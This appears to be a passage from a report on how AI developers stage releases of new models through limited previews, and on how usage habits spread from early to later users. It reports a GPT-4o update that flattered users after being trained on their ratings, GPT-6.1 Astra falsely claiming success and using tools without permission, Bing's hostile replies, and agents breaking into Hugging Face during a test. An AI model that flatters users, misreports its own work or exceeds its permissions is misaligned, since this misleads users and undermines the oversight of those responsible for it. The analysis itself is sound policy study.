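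Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the company could not have discovered such behaviour in a laboratory. This was too generous to Microsoft, because by its own figures about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so even 10,000 typical conversations would have included about 100 long ones. A small team could also have held long conversations on purpose. Microsoft probably had not thought to test them thoroughly, and adding more testers who used the chatbot only for search would not have changed that.

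Microsoft may also have missed a warning. It had been testing versions of its Bing chatbot with some users, including in India. In November 2022, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Bing chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving, and quoted hostile replies much like those that became famous three months later. A pilot can expose a fault without the developer learning about it, and it is unclear whether anyone responsible for the model read this complaint.

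On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five questions per session and 50 per day. The limits stopped the longest conversations without any need to retrain the model, but they also stopped harmless ones, and users complained. Four days later Microsoft raised the limits to six per session and 60 per day, and it kept relaxing them over the following months. It also planned to give the model four times as much source material for factual questions, and in March it let users choose between more precise and more creative answers.

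Microsoft could accept the risk of learning this way because most of the failures were embarrassing rather than dangerous. A developer that gave a model with strong cyber capabilities to an equally varied group might learn just as quickly, but users could exploit the faults they found.

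## How a developer decides to widen access

In 2026 Google and OpenAI usually decided within two weeks whether to let more people use a strong model in limited preview. They described in general terms what they were waiting for, but neither appears to have published in advance what test result would keep a model in preview.

### Evidence in, decision out

Before deciding whether to widen access, a developer gathers evidence from several sources. Its staff test what the model can do and how it behaves, hired testers try to break the safeguards, and pilot users report what went wrong. The developer can then widen access, hold the model back, add safeguards, or withdraw a version that people already have.

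| Decision | Example | Main evidence made public |
|---|---|---|
| Widen | Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | Google's own tests |
| Hold | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Internal tests of honesty and of staying within a task |
| Add safeguards | Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | An outside report of a way around its filters |
| Withdraw | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Users' complaints after release |

A test for wider release constrains a developer only if the developer writes down the passing mark before seeing the results. A company might promise, for example, to keep a model in preview if outside testers get past its cyber filter more than five times in 1,000 attempts. Without such a number, staff facing a launch date can decide that a disappointing result is good enough. Even with a number, a developer may widen access without meeting it, as OpenAI did when it released the full GPT-2 with a detector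 less accurate than the company had said was necessary.

### How long the previews lasted

The table shows the number of days between the first restricted access and the first offer to ordinary paying customers. Exame's *Google libera 'Gemini 4 Argon', modelo de IA mais avançado da empresa* (2026) gives both dates for Argon, and The News International's *Google brings its most powerful AI model to paying subscribers* confirms when Carbon left its preview.

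| Model | First restricted access, 2026 | Wider access, 2026 | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, then Claude Fable 5 | 7 April | 9 June | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 9 July | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Planned in steps over the following days | A few, as planned |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 13 October | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | 10 November | 13 |

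The 63 days in the first row are the gap between two different models, so they measure how long the public waited for that level of capability, not how long Mythos Preview stayed restricted.

OpenAI could widen access to GPT-6 Astra quickly because it limited what the public version would do. Astra was the first model OpenAI classed as "Critical" for cyber risk under its own safety policy, and only a small group of testers got its full cyber capabilities. The version for ChatGPT subscribers and other customers refuses advanced cyber requests.

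Three of the previews lasted exactly 13 days. Both of Google's began on a Wednesday and ended on a Tuesday, as they would under a fixed release calendar. Three cases are too few to prove that there was such a calendar, and the end of the GPT-5.6 preview depended partly on the US government. But Google presented Carbon as clearly stronger than Argon at exploiting software flaws, and might have kept it in preview for longer if it had based the length on risk.

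Some pilot users had even less time. Google gave Carbon to some cyber-defence teams in the first week and planned to add other members of its Fairwind Program gradually, according to Diario TI's *Google presenta Gemini 4 Carbon y lo reserva primero a defensores*. A partner that joined in the second week had a few working days with the model before it opened to all subscribers.

Google also widened access to Carbon less than access to Argon. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reported that Argon went to subscribers on both the $20-a-month Pro plan and the Ultra plan. In the same app, Carbon went only to Ultra subscribers, who pay at least $100 a month. A high price limits the number of users and the demand for computing, but it does little for safety because criminals can pay it too.

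### What a developer can learn in 13 days

Each of the 13-day previews contained about nine working days. That is short even by the standards of outside safety testing, which experts do full time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators commonly get days rather than weeks. Britain's AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest periods described in the paper exceed 20 working days. With more time, testers can design methods for the specific model, fix faults in their own tests and run them again, but the developer has to assign staff to support them and may have to move its release date.

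Some problems show up quickly. Security engineers notice within hours if a filter blocks their normal work, and a model that crashes on large programs will probably do so in the first week. Pilot users can also tell early whether the model does its main task well.

A short preview is likely to miss problems that take longer to appear. A 13-day preview lasts less than half of the 30 days for which Anthropic stores prompts to detect slow attacks. An organisation may need weeks to find out whether a fix the model suggested has broken something else. Users may also check a model's work carefully at first and stop after a long run of good answers, so a short preview could end before they start to trust it too much.

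The developer also needs time to act on pilot users' reports. After the government's June directive, Anthropic worked urgently and still took 19 days to bring Fable 5 back with an improved classifier. If a pilot user reports a similar weakness on the tenth day of a 13-day preview, the developer has three days to understand it, retrain the classifier and test the result. The developer would have to postpone the release or go ahead with a partial fix.

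Members of Fairwind can use Google's Argon without its cyber guardrails, according to Mynavi News' *Google、「Gemini 4 Argon」を一般公開* (2026). Their work can help Google design a filter by showing what legitimate requests look like, but, as with Mythos, it does not test the filter that the public will face.

### What developers say a pilot changed

Google has said more about what people achieved with its models than about what the previews changed. When it widened access to Argon, it reported that code submissions by AI agents inside the company had risen by more than 35% and that rollbacks, in which engineers undo a change, had fallen by nearly a third. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* noted that Chrome engineers had also used Argon to reorganise hundreds of files. These results came from Google's own engineers, so they don't show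 what Fairwind partners found.

Google cited the Carbon pilot, saying the model had quickly helped its first users find zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker (Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*). This is a good argument for having given defenders a head start but a poor one for ending it after 13 days, since attackers with the same ability could find flaws just as quickly.

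Partners may well have influenced the safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* says Google was working with its 650 Fairwind partners to fine-tune deployment and safety measures. But the reports of Carbon's release do not identify a safeguard that Google changed because of the partners. Punto Informatico's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon disponibile per tutti* said only that Google had "probably" strengthened its protections since October.

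Google claimed that those protections block 99% of offensive uses. Without the equivalent figure from the start of the preview, outsiders cannot tell whether the pilot improved that rate. At 99%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would still have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Anthropic has documented more changes, including the looser rules on sharing threat warnings it gave Glasswing members in May. But its improved classifier for Fable 5 resulted from the Amazon report after the public release, not from two months of restricted use by expert defenders.

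### What developers promised in advance

Google's stated conditions for widening access contained no numbers, so almost any outcome short of a disaster could satisfy them. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that Google would open Argon to more people once it was satisfied that the model was robust enough. Franzen (2026) reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that Google promised to release Carbon broadly "as soon as possible" after collecting feedback and adjusting its guardrails.

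Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon with focus on coding* (2026) reported that Google evaluated Argon for malicious use, misalignment and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page take control of a model. On one outside benchmark of prompt injection, attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time against Argon and 0.0% against Carbon. Google cautioned that the result covered only the attacks in the test.

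The evidence on honesty was more mixed. Google said that Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon in internal tests, but Franzen reported that independent testers found a higher rate of hallucination, or invented information, for Carbon on a test of factual knowledge. Both results could be right because the tests differ. Google did not publish its passing mark, so outsiders do not know which result counted toward its decision. Diario TI found no technical report or model card specific to Carbon when it was announced, and no public method or independent check for Google's figures on alignment and honesty.

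Google has also published evidence too late for outsiders to question a release. Its risk report on Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared weeks after the model did, and one AI governance expert called the report "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

Frontier safety frameworks, which are companies' written policies for limiting catastrophic risks from their models, come closest to a general standard for when a model is ready for wider access. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 of these policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under the paper's ideal policy, a company sets one threshold for risk and another for safeguards. If a model becomes capable enough to cross the risk threshold, the company must show that its safeguards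 meet the safeguard threshold, or pause development or deployment until they do.

Actual policies fell far short of this. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. For risk treatment, the part that covers safeguards, the median was 21%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on undefined words such as "severe". Most also used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps such as a pause, and left it unclear who had the final say. The companies tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying which ones or how well they would have to work.

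In their assessment, Stelling and colleagues sort mitigations into security against theft of the model, safeguards against misuse, and processes that provide positive evidence of safety. Their examples of misuse safeguards are further training, filters and monitoring. Staged release is not a separate category, so a company could in principle meet the requirements of all three and still give a new model to everyone on the first day.

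The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy. They also involve subjective judgment, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and the comparison is demanding because airlines and nuclear operators have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that copied its peers' best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

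Companies may also have a legal reason to stay vague. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, so promising less reduces the risk of a fine.

### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. More seriously, it encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI tried to correct the behaviour by changing the model's standing instructions, and on 28 April began restoring the previous version.

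The update had scored well on OpenAI's usual automated tests. The company had also run an A/B test, in which a small share of users receive the new version and the developer compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could confirm or dismiss their concern. It released the update based on the users' reactions and said a week later that this had been the wrong decision.

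A larger A/B test would have made OpenAI more confident in the same misleading result. Adding users reduces random error, but it would not have removed the bias in the ratings, which arose because people often enjoy flattery and so rate flattering answers higher.

OpenAI's training made users' approval harder to interpret. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later concluded that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. It was therefore training the model partly to win approval, then treating approval as evidence that the training had worked.

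The expert testers were few and could not say exactly what was wrong, so their doubts were weak evidence by ordinary standards. The doubts were still valuable because the experts were judging the model's conduct rather than how much they enjoyed the conversation. OpenAI could have held the update for a few days and built a test for what they had noticed. It later promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned an early testing phase for users who choose to give feedback.

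### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in two respects: it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe (*Wall Street Journal* article in Mint, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*).

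Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and avoiding "laziness", the tendency to give up on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness, so a user who asked it to repair a program might have been pleased when it kept working and reported success. The user would learn that the report was false only by checking the work, and might never discover that the model had used a service without permission.

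User approval would have been poor evidence for GPT-6.1 Astra too. People who talked to the flattering GPT-4o could see the answers they were rating, but GPT-6.1 Astra's fault was partly in its account of its own actions, which users would need to rate it fairly. In an internal test, a developer can check that account against a record of every action the model takes.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that internal results can lead a developer to stop a release even when doing so puts it at a considerable competitive disadvantage. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and on the same day Anthropic launched a competing model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The decision also fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to block launches over bad model behaviour.

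OpenAI faced other pressures. Its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test that summer, a Senate hearing on rogue AI was due within days, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from releasing new models without outside safety checks. It had paused training of its most capable models the week before. Releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its instructions would have been hard to defend then, so the decision is uncertain evidence of what OpenAI would do under less pressure.

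Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. OpenAI did not publish its standard, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether an earlier model would have passed.

Accounts of the clearest decision against release in 2026 mention only internal tests, so the developer made it before any known preview and without input from pilot users.

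### The commercial case for a short preview

Suppose a developer is considering another week of preview. Let q be the chance that the week reveals a serious fault that would otherwise reach the public, H the harm that an early discovery would prevent, and C the loss that the delay would cause the company and its future users. Waiting is worthwhile if q × H is greater than C.

Competition makes C large. The News International's *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* described Argon's release as an attempt to recover ground lost to OpenAI and Anthropic, after Google had dropped its planned Gemini 3.5 Pro. Carbon's wider release came within about a day of Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which by Anthropic's account led most benchmarks. With a few more weeks in preview, Google could have lost customers who were choosing a model that month. Delay also hurts the public, since researchers and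 small companies go without a useful tool.

A supporter of short previews can add that q falls quickly, because the same partners doing the same work will find fewer new faults each week. A developer also learns little about rare failures from a preview with a few dozen organisations, however long it runs. H may also be modest for a hosted model, because the developer can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o within days.

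The argument is persuasive for a chatbot with an annoying personality, but much weaker for a model that can write exploits, because withdrawing the model does not take back an exploit that someone has already saved. If a preview has stopped producing new information, the developer can end it, but that leaves customers to discover whatever the preview missed. The developer can instead admit different kinds of users or pay a new team to attack the public filters.

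Delay hurts the company itself, but much of the harm from a premature release falls on others, such as a hospital whose records are stolen. Even a well-run company will therefore be tempted to choose a shorter preview than the public would want. Competition strengthens the temptation, because each company's quick release puts the others at a greater disadvantage if they wait. Stelling and colleagues warn that safety frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors could have a similar effect, since all the companies could lower their standards together.

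OpenAI's experience in September suggests that holding back one model can be bearable. Schenck listed GPT-6.1 Sol among the models released in the same few days, so the company still had something new to offer. A smaller developer with a single product might find that decision much harder.

Fast releases also leave customers less time for their own checks. Larry Dignan, editor in chief of Constellation Insights, said Google's faster pace could shorten the time businesses have to evaluate a model and move their systems to it, Diario TI reported. Carbon, the successor to Argon, entered its preview 15 days after Argon became generally available. A bank that had allowed a month to test Argon would have been about halfway through when Google announced Carbon.

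## How habits pass from first users to later ones

When a developer releases a model to everyone after a two-week preview, few new customers work out for themselves how to use it. Most follow a guide, copy a colleague's settings, or keep the default settings. In each case they may pick up a habit from someone who had the model earlier, such as testing every fix it suggests or accepting them all untested.

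### Routes from one user to the next

Published guides and prompts can reach the most people, because readers need no contact with the writer. A bank's security team might post the prompt it uses to search for flaws, along with the checklist it follows before accepting a repair. Readers may well adopt the prompt and drop the checklist, because the prompt takes seconds to copy and the checklist takes work every time.

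Newcomers can adopt habits with even less effort through shared tools and settings. Many programmers now use coding agents, AI programs that write and run code, and keep standing instructions for them in a text file beside the project's code. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found such files in 2,586 of the 2,853 projects in its sample. If an early user adds a rule to run the tests before reporting success, the agent will normally read that rule whenever anyone uses it on the project, even someone who has never opened the file.

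Such a rule can also stop applying without anyone noticing. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code by default reads a project's AGENTS.md file only if it finds none of its own CLAUDE.md files. An engineer who adds private notes in CLAUDE.local.md, which counts as one of these files, therefore stops the agent from reading the team's rules in AGENTS.md and gets no warning. A company can avoid this by installing its rules on every machine as a managed policy.

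Product defaults influence even users who don't copy others. Developers adjust these defaults partly in response to early feedback. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4o on users' ratings and made it more flattering to everyone. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) notes that a coding agent can also draft a project's first instruction file, following a prompt written by the agent's developer. A team that keeps the draft unchanged has largely accepted that developer's idea of good practice.

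The earliest feedback often comes from the developer's own staff, who may work very differently from customers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that almost all active users at OpenAI use its coding agent, Codex, every week, and that in recent weeks Codex produced more than 99% of the text staff generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined. Settings that suit people who delegate this much could work badly for beginners.

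Training courses can change habits quickly. Microsoft held an internal day of demonstrations and practice with coding agents. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) draws on 609 responses to a survey two weeks later. One participant had since made changes with nearly all the code written by the agent. Another had switched from Claude Code to Copilot CLI, an agent from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. The researchers chose these anecdotes to illustrate their statistics, and neither shows whether the participants checked the agent's work more or less carefully.

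People who change jobs take unwritten habits with them, such as a sense of when to distrust a model's answer. An engineer who left a Glasswing partner for a hospital group could bring months of experience with a restricted model, though a confidentiality agreement might limit what they could explain. Outsiders can rarely observe this transfer because the first employer's records of the engineer's usage end when the engineer leaves.

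Companies also imitate prestigious firms they have no contact with, and in June Anthropic urged others to imitate its partners. The imitator can see which tool a large bank uses, but probably not the team of specialists who check its output.

### Copying on GitHub

Agent skills show in unusual detail how people copy each other's ways of working with AI. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that a coding agent follows with its user's permissions. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) counted more than 2 million listings on one marketplace, four times as many as six months earlier. People mostly reuse skills by copying and editing the files, and nothing tracks the versions.

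*Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) used the dated history of public projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code, to reconstruct which projects had copied skills from which others. The data covered about 2.2 million cases in which a project acquired a skill. One skill containing web design guidelines reached 972 projects through 12 generations of copies. This was exceptional, since most projects shared no skill with any other. Almost all the copies came from a few projects, largely because others copied whole collections from them at once.

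Only 20.9% of copied skills incorporated a later edit to their source. Earlier research found that 47% to 84% of copied code files incorporated security fixes, but the figures are not strictly comparable because some edits to skills may be too minor to be worth copying. If an early user discovers that a published method is unsafe and corrects the original, most of the people who copied it may therefore not benefit.

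Popularity was a poor guide to which projects would be copied. Seddik estimated that reviewing the 100 projects most likely to serve as sources would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of high-risk skills, while reviewing the 100 with the most stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, would have prevented 0.5%. This suggests that a developer who wants safe habits to spread should start with the projects that people copy. It doesn't refute the idea that firms imitate prestigious firms, because a popular project is not the same as a prestigious company.

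Skills often begin outside those collections. When Seddik checked the method against 1,534 records of skills' origins, it identified the recorded source in only 26.7% of cases. Most of the misses occurred because it picked a large collection instead. The study is therefore better evidence about who distributes habits than about who invents them.

AI agents also copy early users. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested which conventions coding agents follow when they extend existing code. The agents never adopted a convention that no local file used, but they adopted one 96% of the time when the local examples fully supported it. The position of the examples also mattered, as moving two of them to different files raised one agent's adoption from 0 of 15 runs to 15 of 15. The tests covered conventions such as naming and error handling, so they don't show that agents copy security habits in the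 same way. But a careless way of handling errors could spread like this without anyone deciding to copy it.

### What colleagues pass on

Engineers at Microsoft were more likely to try Copilot CLI if people around them already used it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues followed its spread between January and April 2026, comparing engineers within the same division and week. The table shows engineers' odds of trying the tool relative to those with no one around them who had used it in the previous two weeks.

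| Who had used the tool | Odds of trying it | Odds of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's direct manager | +82% | +22% |
| More than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager | +216% | +66% |

Having a quarter or more of one's regular code reviewers on the tool raised the odds of trying it by 54%.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues could not tell whether engineers tried the tool because their colleagues used it or because engineers with the same interests tend to work together and might have tried it anyway. Managers who use a tool may also instruct their teams to use it. Trying a tool does not always lead to a habit. Colleagues' use predicted first use better than continued use, and engineers who had relied on GitHub's older Copilot assistant were more likely to try the new tool but less likely to keep using it. The study did not measure whether anyone used it safely.

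People who work together do not always adopt the same habits. *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025) interviewed pairs of developers on the same team, one a frequent user of generative AI and the other not, which suggests that a colleague's example often fails to persuade. An earlier field experiment, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), compared office workers who had many colleagues with Copilot licences to those who had few. Even in the first group, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had access, so the experiment may have been unable to detect changes that require most of a team to take part.

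Some companies appoint "champions" to try a tool and tell their peers about it. In interviews for *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (2025), people described choosing champions who were open to technology and avoiding those who resisted change. This approach makes sense for spreading a tool, but it may exclude sceptics who would have warned colleagues about its faults. A developer that fills a pilot with enthusiastic customers runs the same risk.

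### Rogers and von Hippel on early users

*Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), by the sociologist Everett Rogers, is the best-known account of how new things spread. Rogers called the first 2.5% of people to adopt something innovators and the next 13.5% early adopters. An early majority and a late majority follow, and the last 16% are laggards. Early adopters are especially influential because their peers respect them and watch how the new thing works for them. Adoption is faster when people can try the new thing on a small scale and see what it did for others.

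Rogers described people who largely choose when to adopt. In a limited preview the developer sets the order, so a late user may be just as eager as an early one. Later users may also not follow the first users' example, since a rural clinic is unlikely to compare itself with JPMorganChase. Outsiders can't try the model and may hear little about its results. Rogers's account fits better once a model is generally available, or inside a company such as Microsoft, where engineers can decide whether to use a tool.

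In 1986 the economist Eric von Hippel described lead users, who have a need months or years before most of the market and expect to gain a lot from meeting it. They often build their own solutions, which give companies an early look at what other customers will want.

Glasswing's partners fit part of this description, because they urgently needed to find flaws in their software. But they are lead users only for organisations that will later have the same need. A clinic without programmers will probably never want to search millions of lines of code itself, and will want a supplier to do it. Vetting can also exclude the people whose unexpected uses would be most informative, such as those who turned to Bing Chat for entertainment. Pilot users who are not allowed to build products on a restricted model have less room to invent anything.

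### A planted belief that outlived its planters

In 1961 the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell planted a false belief in small groups and studied what happened to it as the members changed. They used an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. People judging without outside influence estimated the movement at about 4 inches. Each starting group included one to three collaborators who claimed to see 15 or 16 inches. After each round of estimates, one person left, starting with the collaborators, and was replaced by a newcomer who didn't know about the plan.

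The newcomers went along with the exaggeration at first, then helped pass it on to others. It lasted for several replacements after the last collaborator had left. But each newcomer tended to guess a little lower than the people they had learned from, so the groups drifted back towards the natural estimate. Adding more collaborators at the start made little clear difference.

In *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the belief had faded quickly because it was so implausible. In the 1970s they repeated the experiment with groups of four teenage boys, using two planted ranges that allowed more variation. Groups without collaborators settled at about 4 to 6 inches.

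| Generation after the last collaborator left | Estimates still within a planted range of 9–15 inches | Estimates still within a planted range of 15–21 inches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 63% |
| 2 | 83% | 28% |
| 4 | 72% | 5% |
| 6 | 37% | 1% |
| 8 | 27% | 2% |

The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only two groups for each range, but the difference between the columns is large. The planted norm lasted longer when it was closer to what people would have said anyway.

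Effort had a similar effect in a 1971 experiment by Karl Weick and David Gilfillan, which MacNeil and Sherif also describe. Groups of three had to choose, without talking to one another, numbers that added up to a target. Groups that started with a complicated procedure had replaced it with an easier one by the fourth generation. Groups that started with an easy procedure kept it through all 11 generations, even though other methods would have worked just as well.

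Careful use of AI often resembles the complicated procedure, because reading every line of a suggested fix is tedious and accepting it is easy. First users who want a check to survive would do better to make it quick, or have the software run it automatically, than to urge later users to be diligent. The comparison is limited because participants in the dark room faced no penalty for wrong estimates, whereas a check that occasionally catches a serious mistake gives people a reason to keep doing it.

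### Chosen pupils in 56 schools

In *Changing climates of conflict* (January 2016), Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow tested whether a few pupils could change what a whole school regarded as normal. They mapped the social networks of 56 schools with a total of 24,191 pupils. In randomly chosen schools, they then randomly selected groups of 20 to 32 pupils and encouraged them to take a public stand against conflict.

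The original estimate was that disciplinary reports of conflict fell by 30% compared with the other schools. *Correction* (2018) lowered this to 25%, because the first figure came partly from rounding, and noted that the overall effect was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The true average effect could therefore be much smaller than 25%, or even zero.

*Changing climates of conflict* (2016) reports that the effect was stronger when the group included more "social referents", pupils who attract a lot of attention from others. Developers usually choose pilot users for their technical skill or the importance of their software, which may have little to do with how much attention their peers pay them. A well-liked maintainer of a small open-source project might influence more programmers than a security director whose work is confidential. The pupils also acted in public, among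 people they saw every day. Pilot users who cannot discuss their work would have much less influence.

### How large a minority has to be

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, measured how many committed people it takes to overturn an existing convention. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into 10 groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members met in random pairs and each typed a name for a picture of a face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon agreed on one name.

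The researchers then added collaborators who always used a different name. In five groups, the collaborators made up less than 25% of the members and failed every time to change the group's choice. On average, only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, the collaborators made up between 25% and 31%, and in every group most of the other participants switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra collaborator made the difference between failure and success.

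Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure, and their model gives different thresholds depending, for example, on how much of the past people remember. Their participants were also paid to agree. The result therefore does not show that a developer needs to train a quarter of its users. Some AI habits do depend on agreement, such as how a team marks code that an agent wrote. But an engineer can check answers without colleagues doing the same, so there may be no tipping point for that habit.

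The result is more useful for thinking about small groups than about a model's eventual users as a whole. Fifty organisations are a tiny share of those users, while two careful engineers make up a quarter of a team of eight. The result is also more useful for thinking about the pace of expansion. Jacobs and Campbell replaced one person at a time, so each newcomer had a group of experienced members to learn from. Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200, which made newcomers roughly three quarters of the membership almost at once. A developer that wants early norms to last therefore has some reason to admit people in smaller batches.

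### A simple model of copying

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a share s(0) of the first users work safely, for example by testing each repair before installing it. Each newcomer copies someone from the previous generation with probability c. Otherwise the newcomer follows the product's default, under which a share b work safely. The share of safe users in the next generation is then c times the share in the last one, plus (1 − c) times b. Repeating this for g generations gives:

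s(g) = b + cᵍ(s(0) − b)

The gap between the share of current users who work safely and the share who would do so by default shrinks by the same factor with each new group of users. If 90% of the first users work safely, 30% would do so by default, and newcomers copy current users with probability 0.7 and otherwise follow the default, the safe share falls to 72% in the second group, 59% in the third and 51% in the fourth. It eventually approaches 30%, however careful the first users were.

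| Case | First users | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful first users, weak default (b = 0.3, c = 0.7) | 90% | 72% | 59% | 51% | 30% |
| The same, with more copying (c = 0.9) | 90% | 84% | 79% | 74% | 30% |
| Careful first users, strong default (b = 0.8, c = 0.7) | 90% | 87% | 85% | 83% | 80% |
| Careless first users, strong default (b = 0.8, c = 0.7) | 30% | 45% | 56% | 63% | 80% |

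By the third generation, users behave more safely if the first users were careless and the default was strong than if the first users were careful and the default was weak. The first users' behaviour has a weight of cᵍ in generation g, and the default has the rest. With c at 0.7, the default has slightly more than half the weight in the second generation. In the third, raising the default's safe share by 10 percentage points raises that generation's safe share by about 6.6 points, while the same improvement among the first users raises it by about 3.4.

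This happens because each generation of users encounters the default directly, but learns the first users' habits only through a chain of people copying one another. A developer also controls the default, so it can make software run a test before installing a repair, but it can't ensure that a bank's good example reaches a clinic.

The model leaves out the possibility that first users change the default through their feedback, which could matter more than their example. If their reports persuade the developer to build in an automatic test, their influence becomes permanent, even if nobody copies them. First users who complain that the test slows them down may also persuade the developer to remove it for everyone.

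The calculation in the table also assumes that people copy safe and unsafe habits equally often, but the dark-room experiments suggest that they copy some habits more than others. Almost nobody in those experiments would have given estimates in the planted ranges on their own, so b was close to zero. The results therefore imply a c of roughly 0.84 for the more plausible range and 0.43 for the less plausible one. If safe work is slower than careless work, c may similarly be lower for safe habits, and the safe share would fall faster than in the table.

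On GitHub, almost everyone copied from a few sources rather than at random, so one good or bad collection could change the outcome far more than an average suggests. People also learn from their own mistakes, which could keep the share of users with safe habits well above the default. A habit that was safe with one model may be inadequate for the next, so later users could be less protected than the first even if they copied perfectly.

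## What pilot users have taught others about safe use

The security partners in Project Glasswing are the best-documented pilot users so far, and Anthropic has urged other organisations to copy their methods. There is good evidence that the partners found many flaws, less evidence that they worked carefully, and very little that people outside the project adopted their methods.

### What the partners found

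On 22 May 2026, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Most had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws of all severities in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

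According to CNA, Anthropic reported on 6 October that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that its own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. These totals cover all severities, so they can't be compared directly with the 10,000 in May. More than 33,000 of the flaws had so far been rated high or critical.

The partners supplied the 129,000 figure themselves. ETV Bharat noted that it came from a survey of some partners, with 33 reports, and that organisations had sorted their findings differently. "Verified" may therefore not mean the same thing in every report. One company might count a flaw only after reproducing it, while another might count it once an engineer had read the model's explanation and agreed.

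The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. Glasswing had about 200 members from June, so a factor of five roughly fits the assumption that members who didn't answer found nearly as many flaws each as those who did. That assumption may be too generous, because the partners with the most to report had the most reason to answer.

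Partners and Anthropic had released more than 9,300 patches by then, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. That is about 7% of the combined total of flaws. The share of flaws repaired could be higher, because one patch can fix several flaws and partners may not have reported every repair.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, because attackers could use them. For its own open-source scans, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding and reveals the details later, so anyone can confirm that it has not changed them. There is no such public record for the partners' 129,000 flaws.

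### How carefully they worked

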